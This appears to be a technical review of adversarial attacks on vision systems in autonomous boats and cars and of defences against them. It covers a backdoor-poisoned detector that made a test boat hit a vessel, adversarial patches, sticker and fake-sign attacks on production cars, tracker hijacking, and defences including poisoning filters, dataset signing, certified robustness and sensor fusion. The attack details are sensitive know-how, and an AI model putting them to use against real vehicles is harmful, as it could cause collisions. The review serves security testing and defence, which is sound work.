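The module itself had no defences against adversarial attacks. It did not filter camera images before analysing them, and it had no second type of sensor to check the camera against. An outsider could also learn whether the detector had seen an object by watching whether the boat stopped or carried on. Each attempt at sea would take time and give the attacker only one yes-or-no answer, so building a substitute from the public YOLOv8 model would probably be quicker.

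The developers had made one good choice in collecting the images themselves, partly from the web, and not sending them to outside labellers. This left fewer people who could corrupt the labels.

In a follow-up paper, *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology* (2025), Walter, Vineetha Harish and colleagues ran penetration tests, or authorised break-ins, on real AI systems, remote operation centres and autonomous vessels. They combined the results into one case study of the possible consequences of poorly secured technology. According to the University of Plymouth's *SAIMAS* project page, this work focused on the computers and networks that host the AI. These matter because an intruder who controlled the operation centre's screens could hide a detector's mistake from the operator ashore.

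### A backdoor that caused a collision

To poison the detector, the team acted as an attacker with access to a developer's computer, such as a disgruntled employee. They installed a program that altered the stored images and labels. The computer's antivirus software did not detect the program. Walter and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the program only edited training data, while antivirus software looks for actions such as opening a hidden connection to the attacker.

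The altered images contained a multicoloured pattern that served as the trigger. The team relabelled vessels showing the pattern as a new class, which the module did not treat as a contact. The team could also tamper with the validation and test images, so the developers' checks would not reveal the attack.

At sea, the poisoned detector recognised an ordinary vessel correctly. When the team displayed the trigger as a multicoloured flag, the detector misclassified the vessel immediately, even from far away. The boat running the model did not stop, and it hit the vessel.

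A separate, untouched set of test images exposes only some types of poisoning. An attacker can put a watermark on every vessel in the training, validation and test data, so that the model learns to look for the watermark. The model then scores well on the tampered test set but fails on ordinary vessels, which a clean test set would reveal at once. With Bauza's backdoor, the detector instead worked on ordinary vessels and failed on those carrying the trigger, so it would have passed a clean test as well.

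The trigger worked most reliably when the sun was behind the boat. Salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened both ordinary detection and the attack. Bright patterns fooled the detector from farther away than marine camouflage did, which suggests that an attacker at sea must give up some concealment to gain range.

Larger triggers also worked from farther away. The team tried sizes from an A4 sheet to a 2-by-1-metre plastic panel. If the detector needs the pattern to cover a certain number of pixels, range grows roughly in proportion to the pattern's width and height, so the panel should work at five to seven times the distance of the sheet. Range matters because if the boat loses sight of a vessel only when it is 20 metres away, it may already have stopped for it. Walter and colleagues give no distances or success rates and leave measuring these effects to later work.

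### Attacks on the finished model

The team also attacked a clean detector by altering its input images. The detector had found a boat in one photograph with a confidence of 0.82. Small changes across the image lowered the score below the module's threshold of 0.3, and the boat disappeared from the output. Changing a single pixel has fooled models that classify small images, but it was less effective on images from Bauza's high-resolution camera. Changing 50 pixels had limited success.

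Walter and colleagues judged these attacks impractical at sea for two reasons. The attacker would have to compute the changes to each frame within about 17 milliseconds, because the camera delivers 60 frames a second. They would also need access to the boat's computer to alter the video, and someone with that access could take over the steering by simpler means. The second reason is stronger, because faster methods, or a single change that works on many frames, could remove the time limit. The best protection is therefore to control who can reach the computer, particularly while the boat is in transport or storage.

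An adversarial patch needs no such access, and the team considered it one of the most likely attacks on Bauza. They made one with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates candidate patterns, keeps those that lower the detector's confidence most, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. The algorithm ran for 100 generations of 20 candidates each, about 2,000 trials in total, and required no knowledge of the model's internals. When the team placed the finished patch over a vessel's wheelhouse in an image, the detector no longer found the vessel.

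That result is weaker evidence than the backdoor trial. The team added the patch digitally instead of printing it, so the test did not expose it to glare, spray or a change of angle. Light, rain and waves had also already reduced the detector's confidence to 0.57, so the patch had to lower the score by only 0.27 to reach the threshold, compared with a drop of 0.52 for the clearer photograph. An attacker might well choose such weather, but this result does not show that the patch would work on a bright day.

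The team assessed the risk of model theft but did not attempt it. Few people could see the detector's output, the training data were not sensitive, and anyone could build a similar detector cheaply. The team still suggested hiding the exact confidence scores, but the operator uses those scores to judge what the camera has found. Rounding them, which the team also proposed, seems a better compromise.

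### What a filter for poisoned images leaves behind

The team also built a defence against poisoning, a neural network that flags training images that look poisoned. It flagged 71% of the poisoned images it had not seen before (a recall of 0.71), and 88% of the images it flagged were actually poisoned (a precision of 0.88).

Suppose a company has 10,000 training images, of which an attacker has poisoned 100. With a recall of 0.71, the filter would find 71 of the poisoned images and leave 29 in the dataset. If the precision were still 0.88, the filter would flag about 81 images for staff to review, only about 10 of them clean.

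The precision may not hold on the company's dataset, because it depends on how common poisoned images are. Walter and colleagues do not state what share of their test images were poisoned. Researchers often use equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, as Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) did when they tested a different filter in *AutoDetect*. If Walter and colleagues did the same, their filter wrongly flagged nearly 10 per cent of clean images. The company's dataset contains 9,900 clean images, so the same error rate would produce far more false alarms.

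| | Assumed test set | Company's dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 500 | 100 |
| Clean images | 500 | 9,900 |
| Poisoned images flagged | 355 | 71 |
| Clean images flagged | 48 | about 960 |
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.07 |

About 14 of every 15 flagged images would be clean. The filter would still save work, since staff could find 71 of the 100 poisoned images by checking about a tenth of the dataset. But a company that deleted every flagged image automatically would lose almost a tenth of its clean data and keep 29 poisoned images.

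It is hard to say whether 29 images are enough for a backdoor. Walter and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which poisoning less than 0.1 per cent of the data was enough, which would be fewer than 10 images here. Detectors may need far more. Liezenga and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, poisoned detectors that distinguish civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. With 20 per cent of the images poisoned, at most 10 per cent of attacks succeeded. With 40 per cent poisoned, up to 52 per cent succeeded, but the detector was noticeably worse on clean images, which would alert its owner. It also mislabelled many images that had no trigger, so the false labels may have caused more of the errors than the trigger did.

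The TNO results seem to conflict with the collision at sea. Walter and colleagues do not report how much of their data they poisoned, so nobody can compare the two attacks directly. How each team placed the trigger during training may partly explain the difference.

### Triggers that work outside the laboratory

Like an adversarial patch, a trigger has to work at many distances and angles, but a detector may have learned to recognise it in only one position. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested a detector trained with a trigger in the top left corner of each image. When they moved the trigger across 144 positions, triggers up to 40 pixels wide succeeded only about 4 per cent of the time on average. In a related test, a 50-pixel trigger succeeded 87 per cent of the time at its original size and position, but less often when they resized it.

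Liu and colleagues overcame this by using an ordinary mug as the trigger. They photographed it from several angles and inserted it at different sizes and positions during training. The Plymouth team's method also allowed the trigger's size, position and orientation to vary, whereas the TNO team kept theirs in the top left corner when they tested the attack. That difference could help explain why the flag worked from a distance.

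Adding more poisoned data may not make a badly designed attack work. *BadDet+* (2026) reports that earlier attacks on detectors had limited practical effect and in some cases still failed after a large increase in the share of poisoned images. An attacker who controls the training has more ways to make a backdoor reliable. A company may therefore face a greater risk from a ready-trained model of doubtful origin than from a few poisoned images in a dataset it uses to train its own model.

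Research on cars has moved towards backdoor triggers that look ordinary on a street. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), a traffic cone set off a backdoor in four real driving scenes. The paper also presents a trigger that looks like mud. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes how a printed sticker could make a model that labels every pixel of a road scene miss a pedestrian or a vehicle. The attacker needs to alter only some of the training data and does not need to see the model.

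A backdoor trigger can be a pattern of movement rather than an object. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), a poisoned driving model behaves unsafely when nearby cars move in a particular pattern. The researchers also trained the model to behave normally when the pattern was inexact, so that ordinary traffic would not set off the backdoor. Searching the training images for strange patches would not reveal this trigger, and test drivers would be unlikely to reproduce it by chance.

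Some attacks leave the labels or target images untouched. *BadDreamer* (2026) targets world models, which predict the next frames of a driving video. The attacker adds an oncoming rider to four frames and leaves the next four, which never contained a rider, unchanged. The model learns to predict that this rider will vanish, so a planner that relies on the prediction treats the road as clear. Checking only the later frames for tampering would miss the attack because they are genuine. A better check would examine the whole clip for the rider's unexplained disappearance.

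Ingle, Patil and Pawale (2025) tested an attack on ship detection in *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM*. They slightly altered the parts of public Singapore harbour images that a model relied on most, and kept the labels correct. They report that detection accuracy fell considerably, especially for small and medium-sized vessels. Asking several people to label each image would not expose this attack, since they would all agree on the right label. However, the experiment was digital and aimed to degrade a detector the researchers had retrained themselves, so it is weaker evidence of danger at sea than the flag trial.

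### Tracing data and screening models

Walter and colleagues recommend hashing the training data, storing it in a secure area and logging access. Hashes and signatures can protect a dataset just as they protect a model file. Once staff have checked the images and labels, the dataset's owner signs a list of the files' hashes with a key kept on another computer. The developers check the files against that list before each training run.

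For the company with 10,000 images, this check would find all 100 poisoned files without false alarms if the attacker altered them after the owner signed the list. The tampering on the Plymouth computer was of this kind. The check would also show which files to restore from a backup. The separate key is essential because an intruder who can edit the images can probably also edit a list of hashes stored beside them.

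A signed dataset, like a signed model, may have been poisoned before it was signed. An attacker could publish altered photographs where a developer is likely to collect them, or, as Liezenga and colleagues suggest, attach patches to real vehicles and buildings that the developer's cameras will film. In the second case, even the original photograph contains the trigger. The developer therefore also needs a record of who took each image, where, and when. If a pattern later turns out to be a trigger, engineers can use that record to find other images from the same source and retrain without them.

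A filter can check images that lack a trustworthy history. Liezenga and colleagues' filter uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. Because the network was trained on ordinary photographs, it rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly, and a large error in one area suggests a patch. Given one poisoned and one clean image chosen at random, the filter gave the poisoned image the higher score 94 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. It could barely detect patches 10 or 15 pixels wide in images 320 pixels wide. It was also worse at detecting a picture of a banana than a chessboard pattern, so it might be less reliable with a mug or a traffic cone.

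The filter needs clean images for comparison, but 99 were enough for the military vehicles, and a small company could check that many by hand.

A buyer who receives only a finished model has to screen the model instead. Training a public detector further on the buyer's own images is no substitute for screening, because further training does not reliably remove a backdoor, according to earlier work that Walter and colleagues cite. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a method that examines a detector's raw predictions, before the software removes duplicate boxes. The researchers assembled 288 detectors to test it, including 216 with backdoors that made them relabel, miss or invent objects. The triggers varied in design, size and position.

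The large share of backdoored models makes it easier to compare methods, but a buyer will rarely see such a high share. If one supplied model in 100 has a backdoor, a screening test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models will raise about five false alarms for each backdoored model it could catch. The buyer should therefore question the supplier and run further tests before rejecting a flagged model.

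A boat builder should start with signing, because it takes little effort and reliably shows whether anything was tampered with afterward. The dataset's owner can be responsible for it, and the signed list and the result of each comparison serve as evidence. Filters and model screening are more useful for outside material, for which the builder has no trusted original.

### How far the results reach

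Bauza's module was a new prototype with one type of sensor and no defences against adversarial attacks, so simple attacks were enough. The trials show that a backdoor introduced on a developer's computer can cause a real collision, but not how often the same attack would succeed against a vessel whose owner signs the data, filters the images and compares the camera with radar.

The testers also knew the boat unusually well. They worked at the university that operates it, and Aaron Barrett, one of RED-AI's three authors, appears to have designed the dropout module. This access suits a worst-case test and probably made the sea trials possible, but an outsider would have to discover much of what the team already knew. A team with no stake in the boat might also have looked for different weaknesses. Other researchers cannot easily check the results because the team withheld the supporting data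 for security reasons.

The boat may have changed since then. The University of Plymouth agreed a contract with the company Robosys to fit Bauza with software that includes radar and collision avoidance. Defence Blog's *Royal Navy awards contract for AI-powered unmanned vessel* adds that the software overlays AIS data on the operator's display, and that installation was scheduled for the third quarter of 2025. Tam reports that combining radar, cameras and other sensors reduced errors and the risk from attacks. Walter and colleagues later built a system that checks sensors against one another.

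Radar should make it harder to use a flag to hide a vessel, but only if the new software stops the boat when radar and camera disagree. If the software follows the camera instead, the old backdoor could still cause a collision. The refit also adds a new supplier and new code that the original test did not cover. Under RED-AI, changes of this size call for a new threat model and another round of test attacks at sea.

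## Traffic-sign attacks and the case for testing the whole vehicle

The Plymouth team judged its flag attack by whether the boat hit another vessel. Researchers who attack traffic-sign recognition usually count only how often a model misreads a sign. Tests on production cars and in driving simulators show that this count predicts poorly what the car will do.

### The stop-sign stickers of 2017

Much of this research goes back to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), in which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign to make a model classify it as a speed limit sign. They designed the stickers to look like graffiti. They optimised the pattern over many photographs so that it would keep working as a car approached, and they penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce.

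The researchers filmed the stickered stop sign with a phone mounted on a car, driving at up to 20 mph, and ran every tenth frame through a classifier. One classifier, LISA-CNN, read the sign as a 45 mph limit in 84.8 per cent of those frames. The stickers designed for a second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, worked in 87.5 per cent of the frames tested.

Those figures are for two models that the researchers had built themselves and whose parameters they knew. The car only carried the phone. The tests included no detector, which a car needs to find signs in a whole street scene, and no software to track the sign or brake for it. Eykholt and colleagues cropped the signs by hand instead. When they cropped less precisely, the stickers produced the intended speed limit about 70 per cent of the time on the first model and 60 per cent on the second. The models gave a wrong answer of some kind 90 and 100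 per cent of the time, respectively.

A reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), appeared within months. But Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to YOLO detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

Some researchers still test recognition models without the rest of the vehicle. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them at several distances, including half a metre, and ran the photographs through the models. This can show that a pattern survives printing, but a car must recognise a stop sign from much farther away than half a metre to stop in time.

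### Sticker attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The attacks use stickers to try to hide a sign from the car. The team had no access to the cars' software, so it designed the stickers on two public detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. With three attacks and two detectors, these five pairings of car and sign type gave 30 combinations.

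The team ran each combination three times, and 28 of the 30 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the papers that had introduced the attacks. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car on every run, so the low average understates the risk to that car. One of them used an attack that had transferred only 18.9 per cent of the time in its original paper.

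Wang and colleagues investigated why most attacks failed and found that several of the cars store the signs they have read. In one test, they showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software usually keeps a lost object for at most three seconds.

With this memory, one correct reading is enough for the car, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed throughout the approach. An attacker who wants the car to read a fake sign needs to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues put this into a formula. Let *d* be the distance at which the car can first read the sign, *v* its speed, and *t* the time it needs to store a reading. The car then has *m* = *d*/(*vt*) chances to store the sign. If the attack succeeds with probability *f* at each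 chance, independently of the others, then:

Hiding a real sign: *f*^*m*

Planting a fake sign: 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

With *f* = 0.6 and five chances, hiding succeeds 7.8 per cent of the time and planting 99 per cent. The full formula also lets *f* vary with distance. When applied to measurements of one published pair of attacks, it gives success rates of 45.1 per cent for hiding and 87.6 per cent for planting. A simple count of frames had ranked the attacks in the opposite order, with hiding about three times as successful as planting.

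The formula also suggests that the car-park tests made the cars seem harder to attack than they would be at normal road speeds. The team drove at 5 mph for safety, starting outside the range of about 50 metres within which each car could read the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, but less than four seconds at 30 mph. If storing a sign takes one second, and an attack hides it with 90 per cent probability in each second, the attack succeeds about a tenth of the time at 5 mph and about two-thirds of the time at 30 mph.

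Memory does not fully explain the results either, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed has it. Stickers designed on public detectors may transfer badly to most commercial ones, which nobody outside the companies can inspect. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, since it counts all sales of five brands, and the team tested one model from each of four.

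### Fake signs that cars accept

Results on the road have since supported the formula's prediction about fake signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes using an image generator to design pictures that resemble street art or advertisements but that a car mistakes for a sign. In a survey of 121 people, only 21 per cent thought the attack images contained a real sign.

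The researchers drove two production cars past the pictures ten times in each scenario, clearing the cars' memory between runs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign in 97 per cent of runs. Memory helps this attack in poor light. At night, a detector recognised the fake stop sign in 47.8 per cent of cases, but Ma and colleagues calculate that a system with memory would accept it every time.

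A car that displays a fake sign on its dashboard won't necessarily brake for it, so the team also ran a complete driving system in a simulator. The simulated car stopped for the new fake sign in all ten runs and never stopped for three older ones. A detector recognised the new sign from up to 30 metres away, but one of the older signs only from about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to react.

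A carmaker could try to block fake signs by making the car look longer before it stores a reading. Doubling *t* in the formula halves the number of chances. With *f* = 0.6, going from 5 chances to 2.5 lowers the success rate of planting a fake sign from 99 to 90 per cent, but raises that of hiding a real one from 7.8 to 28 per cent. Adjusting the memory therefore mostly trades one risk for the other. Reducing both requires a model that makes fewer errors, or a second source of information such as a map.

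### How many wrong frames make a wrong decision

Tracking software also makes the car's errors differ from the model's. Suppose the software drops a pedestrian after ten consecutive frames without a detection, and a patch hides the pedestrian in 60 per cent of frames. The patch works only if the missed frames include ten in a row.

| How errors are spread | Calculation | Chance that ten given frames all fail |
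|---|---|---|
| Each frame is independent | 0.6^10 | 0.6% |
| An error follows an error 95% of the time | 0.6 × 0.95^9 | 38% |
| All ten frames succeed or fail together | 0.6 | 60% |

The attacker also gets more than one set of ten frames. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 60 in a two-second approach, and even if the errors were independent, the chance of at least ten consecutive failures in those 60 frames would be about 12 per cent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the angle and light barely change in a thirtieth of a second. A tester who records only the 60 per cent error rate therefore cannot tell whether the patch is nearly harmless or very dangerous, so the record also has to include the order of the errors.

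Many trackers take longer than the one in this example to drop an object that is no longer detected. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) found that with commonly recommended settings, an attacker has to hide an object for 60 consecutive frames. An attack that succeeds in 98 per cent of frames would do this only about 30 per cent of the time if its failures were independent from frame to frame.

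But this protection depends on the attacker ignoring the tracker. Jia and colleagues designed an attack that targets the tracker by making the detector report the object slightly to one side. The tracker registers this as movement, so its estimate drifts away while the real object stays in front of the car. On recorded driving videos, the attack took two or three frames on average. With three frames, it worked nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the object worked at most 25 per cent of the time.

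The same pattern appears in tests with stop signs. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed signs altered by three published attacks, measured how often four detectors missed them, and used those rates in a simulation of a car. The car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the most successful attack had a 71.2 per cent success rate against its detector.

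That 71.2 per cent is itself misleading. It averages the detector's miss rates over nine distance ranges, from 4 to 45 metres, but this detector could not find even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres. Its average miss rate for the unaltered sign was 66 per cent, so most of the attack's apparent success came from signs the detector would have missed anyway. The attacks were weaker at the shorter distances that matter for braking. One detector still found the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and at 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop.

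The simulation may have made the car look safer than it was, because it dropped detections at random within each distance range and so made the errors independent. It also made the car look safer by using attacks that weren't designed for the car as a whole. When the team designed an attack around the car's braking distance and tracking, the share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign rose by around 70 percentage points.

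### When other software overrules the model

A car may also contain software that corrects the model's decision. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* by placing adversarial patches in the streets of CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. They tested three driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. Each agent is a complete program that turns camera images into steering and speed. The attacker knew the parameters of each agent's model but had no access to the rest of its software.

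| Attack | Agent | Effect on the model | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | TCP, NEAT and Rails | Called for a stop | Stopped and failed to finish the route |
| Steering | TCP | Aimed the car the wrong way | Kept to its lane |
| Steering, with the GPS rule off | TCP | Aimed the car the wrong way | Left its lane |
| Steering | NEAT | Weakened a right turn | Turned normally |
| Steering, with the GPS rule off | NEAT | Weakened a right turn | Still turned normally |

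TCP and NEAT both follow a rule based on satellite positioning. If the model's planned path points too far from the next point on the route, the agent steers towards that point instead of following the path. This rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in the simulated town. NEAT kept turning even without the rule, probably because of its PID controller, which converts the planned path into steering commands using the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

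The rule did nothing against the stopping attacks, presumably because a stationary car can still point in the right direction. Protecting against false stops requires a different check, such as whether another sensor also reports an obstacle.

Wong and colleagues worked in two locations and do not give an overall rate at which fooled models led to driving failures. They turned off the simulated lighting on the patches because it bleached the colours, and this probably made the attacks easier than they would be outdoors. But their attacker did not adapt to the GPS rule. An attacker who knew its threshold might look for a smaller deviation that stays below it, or spoof the satellite signal the rule depends on. Earlier research also found that such rules sometimes cause mistakes in ordinary driving.

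So far, the surrounding software has mostly made the car safer than its model, but it can also make the car less safe. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) cites research in which small perception errors led to disproportionately large control failures. A carmaker therefore can't estimate the car's error rate by reducing the model's error rate by a fixed amount.

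### Adversarial training and its price

Vehicles still need better models even when the surrounding software improves. The two main ways to strengthen a model during training are adversarial training and certified robustness.

Adversarial training means training on attacked images, as in the experiment with handwritten digits by Goodfellow and colleagues. In its usual form, it solves this problem:

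min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no pixel of δ exceeds ε

For each image x with correct label y, the inner step searches for the change δ that most increases the loss J. The outer step adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss on that changed image. Training repeats both steps many times, which makes it slow.

The resulting model resists the attacks its developers tried, and probably similar ones, but this resistance is not guaranteed. The inner search may miss a worse change, and ε limits how much any pixel may change during training. A sticker completely changes a small number of pixels, so a model trained against faint changes across the image may still misread a sign with a sticker on it.

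Adversarial training usually also makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or similar design. On unaltered images, the adversarially trained models were less accurate by 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they averaged 73.1 per cent on unaltered images and 46.7 per cent under attack. These are general image benchmarks, so the loss on road scenes may differ.

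In a task closer to driving, the training method made a large difference. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) concerns models that match a street photograph to a known place. When the loss of accuracy on unaltered images had to be at most 5 points, plain adversarial training gave no robustness. A newer method stayed within that limit, and the two models it trained found the right place for 47.3 and 55.3 per cent of attacked images. Plain adversarial training could reach slightly higher figures, but only with about three times the loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

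Developers can sometimes use more computing time instead. *AdROD* (2026) describes a driving detector that runs several versions of a model together. One variant of the detector matches an ordinary detector on unaltered images and beats adversarially trained ones, but it needs about 13 times the computation. On an onboard computer, it processed 5.4 frames a second. At that rate, a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.6 metres between frames, which is hard to accept on a busy street.

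*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) applies adversarial training to more than recognition. It adds disturbances at five points inside a driving model, including where the model tracks objects, predicts their motion and plans a path. This seems sensible, because important errors often arise after detection.

### What a certificate covers

Certified robustness means having a proof that, for a given image, no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer, even if the developer never tried that attack.

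PatchCleanser defends against patches by covering parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, positioned so that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever it is. The software runs the classifier once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it accepts that answer, because the patch cannot have influenced the run in which a mask hid it. If some answers differ from the majority, the software adds a second mask to the images that produced them, trying every position. A wrong answer caused by the patch will change when the second mask hides the patch, so the software rejects it. If one of the differing answers stays the same with every second mask, the software accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the majority answer.

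This reasoning holds only if the classifier can read the unpatched sign with any two masks on it. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that an ordinary classifier usually can't. A mask in the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. The proof covered only 4.8 per cent of German traffic-sign images with their best ordinary classifier, and 60.0 per cent after they trained the classifier on masked signs.

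That is real progress, but the proof covers only a single square patch that fills at most 2.4 per cent of the image. On a 76-centimetre stop sign that fills the picture, the largest such patch would be about 12 centimetres wide. The proof does not cover several stickers spread over the sign, as in 2017, or attacks on the detector that must first find the sign.

Saxena and colleagues also attacked the defended classifier with digital patches, and it read 85.7 per cent of the signs correctly. But they had designed those patches against the classifier without its masks. An attacker who took the masks into account would probably do better, and could in principle reduce accuracy towards 60 per cent, but no lower with a patch of that size.

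With the defence, accuracy on unaltered signs was 93.7 per cent, against 99.2 per cent for an undefended classifier. Nearly every sign that a car passes is unaltered, and in 10,000 images of such signs, the number misread would rise from 80 to 630. The defence also needs up to 666 runs of the classifier for each image.

Detectors can be protected with a smaller loss of performance. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which raises an alert if the detector's output does not account for all the evidence of an object in the image. The loss on unaltered images, including driving scenes from the KITTI collection, was below 1 per cent. The proof of protection applies only to patches that hide objects, and only to objects the method can certify. The car must still respond safely to the alert.

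A carmaker should therefore ask a supplier who offers a "certified" model how large an attack the proof covers, what share of the carmaker's own images it covers, and how many extra mistakes the model makes on ordinary roads.

### Testing for harm

Neither defence removes the need to test the complete vehicle. Before each release, the test team should run its attacks on the vehicle as well as on the perception model, under the conditions in which the vehicle will drive and with an adaptive attacker. The head of testing should record the vehicle's behaviour as well as the model's output.

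Measuring harm requires more than a pass-or-fail result. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how much of its route a car completes, and separately counts collisions, departures from the road, deviations from the route, time-outs and times the car stands still. A car that freezes in a quiet street and a car that swerves into oncoming traffic both fail to finish the route, but the second failure is much worse. A freeze on a motorway could be just as bad, so testers should also record where the car froze.

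Testers need to run the same route without the attack for comparison. In the *ReasonBreak* (2026) simulations, an attack sometimes reduced one kind of incident because the car had already been driving unsafely and the attack pushed it away from its original mistake. Someone who looked only at the total could conclude that the attack was harmless.

Realistic test conditions include those that favor the attacker. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. They also describe reflective patches that confuse sign recognition only when headlights shine on them at night, so a daytime test would miss them. Realistic conditions also include high speed, since a fast car has fewer chances to read a sign.

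Evidence beyond the tracker and stop-sign experiments also supports testing defences against an adaptive attacker. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences on 11 detectors and found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass the defences. It also found that how well the detector still found the attacked object was a better guide to a defence's value than how well the defence located the patch. A test that scores a defence on locating the patch may therefore give a misleading measure of how well it protects the detector.

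Testing every attack on a real car would take too long. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per production car to run 14 signs three times each. A team can use recorded images to find promising attacks, run those in a simulator that lets the car react, and take the most harmful ones to a test track. The team should not discard an attack at the first step just because it works in only a few frames, since a fake sign may need to work only once.

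The track tests then need enough runs to put a useful upper limit on the attack's success rate. If an attack fails in all three runs, the team can rule out only success rates above 63 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Thirty failures in thirty runs would lower that limit to about 10 per cent.

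## Checking sensors against one another at sea and on the road

A printed patch can hide a boat from a camera but does not change the boat's radar echo. If a vehicle has several kinds of sensor, software can compare their reports, and an attacker may need to deceive more than one of them. Sensor fusion is therefore a popular recommendation. Of the 48 studies Khan and colleagues reviewed, 16 propose it as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question.

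Bauza's collision-avoidance software relied on a single camera. In 2025 Walter and colleagues on the Plymouth team presented the Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR) system, which compares camera data with radar and AIS data. In their tests, it worked very well against a single false object but much less well against several. Its scoring rule could also make an operator less confident that a real boat is there.

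### Three checks and one score

DFCR starts with one picture that combines the camera's view with the boat's radar and AIS displays. Three YOLOv8 detectors, one for each source, search this picture and list every contact with its type, position and confidence. Software then applies three checks.

The agreement check looks for a matching contact from another source. The position check tests whether the matching contacts are in the same place. Radar and AIS show the sea from above and the camera shows it from the side, so the software converts between them with a homography, a grid of nine numbers that maps points on one flat surface to points on another. Because the conversion is inexact, the position check treats a near miss as a likely match and a wide miss as an unlikely one. The size check compares the length and width that a ship broadcasts over AIS with the size of its radar echo, and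 a small trained model classifies the combination as plausible or anomalous.

The team checked size because it had fooled a simpler fusion system by placing false AIS messages over a small real object, such as a buoy, which supplied genuine radar and camera contacts. If the false message describes an oil tanker, the buoy's echo is far too small to match, and the message fails the check.

An attacker could instead claim to be a small boat. Walter and colleagues think an attacker would gain little practical benefit from a false ship matched to an object of the same size. That seems too optimistic for Bauza, which loitered for any contact when it lost its link, so a false dinghy would have stopped it as effectively as a false tanker.

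The position check is also better at confirming direction than distance. From a camera 2 metres above the water, a boat 200 metres away appears 0.57 degrees below the horizontal, and a boat 400 metres away appears 0.29 degrees below it. If the hull pitches by a third of a degree and the software does not correct for it, a boat at one distance can be mistaken for a boat at the other.

Each check changes the contact's confidence score C by a fixed step δ:

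C_new = C_old + δ if the contact passes, or C_old − δ if it fails

The developer chooses the steps, and the score must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose a contact starts at 0.9, every step is 0.3, and the results are pass, pass, fail.

Limiting the score at every step: 0.9 + 0.3 → 1.0; 1.0 + 0.3 → 1.0; 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7

Limiting it once at the end: 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.2 → 1.0

Walter and colleagues limit the score after each check in their step-by-step algorithm, but only once, at the end, in their formula for the final score. The difference matters most for the false tanker on the buoy, which passes the agreement and position checks but fails the size check. If the score is limited only at the end, the operator sees 1.0 and no sign of the failed check.

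Limiting the score at every step preserves that warning, but the final score then depends on the order of the checks. If the same contact failed the first check and passed the other two, its score would go from 0.9 to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.0. A builder could avoid the problem by showing the operator which checks failed, as well as the score. This would also help the operator distinguish a blurred but genuine contact from a sharp one that no other sensor supports, since both might score 0.3.

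### What the four experiments found

The team tested DFCR on data that Bauza recorded off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. They measured squared error, which is the square of the difference between a contact's score and its true value (1 for a real contact, 0 for a false one), and averaged it over all contacts. For example, a false contact with a score of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.49.

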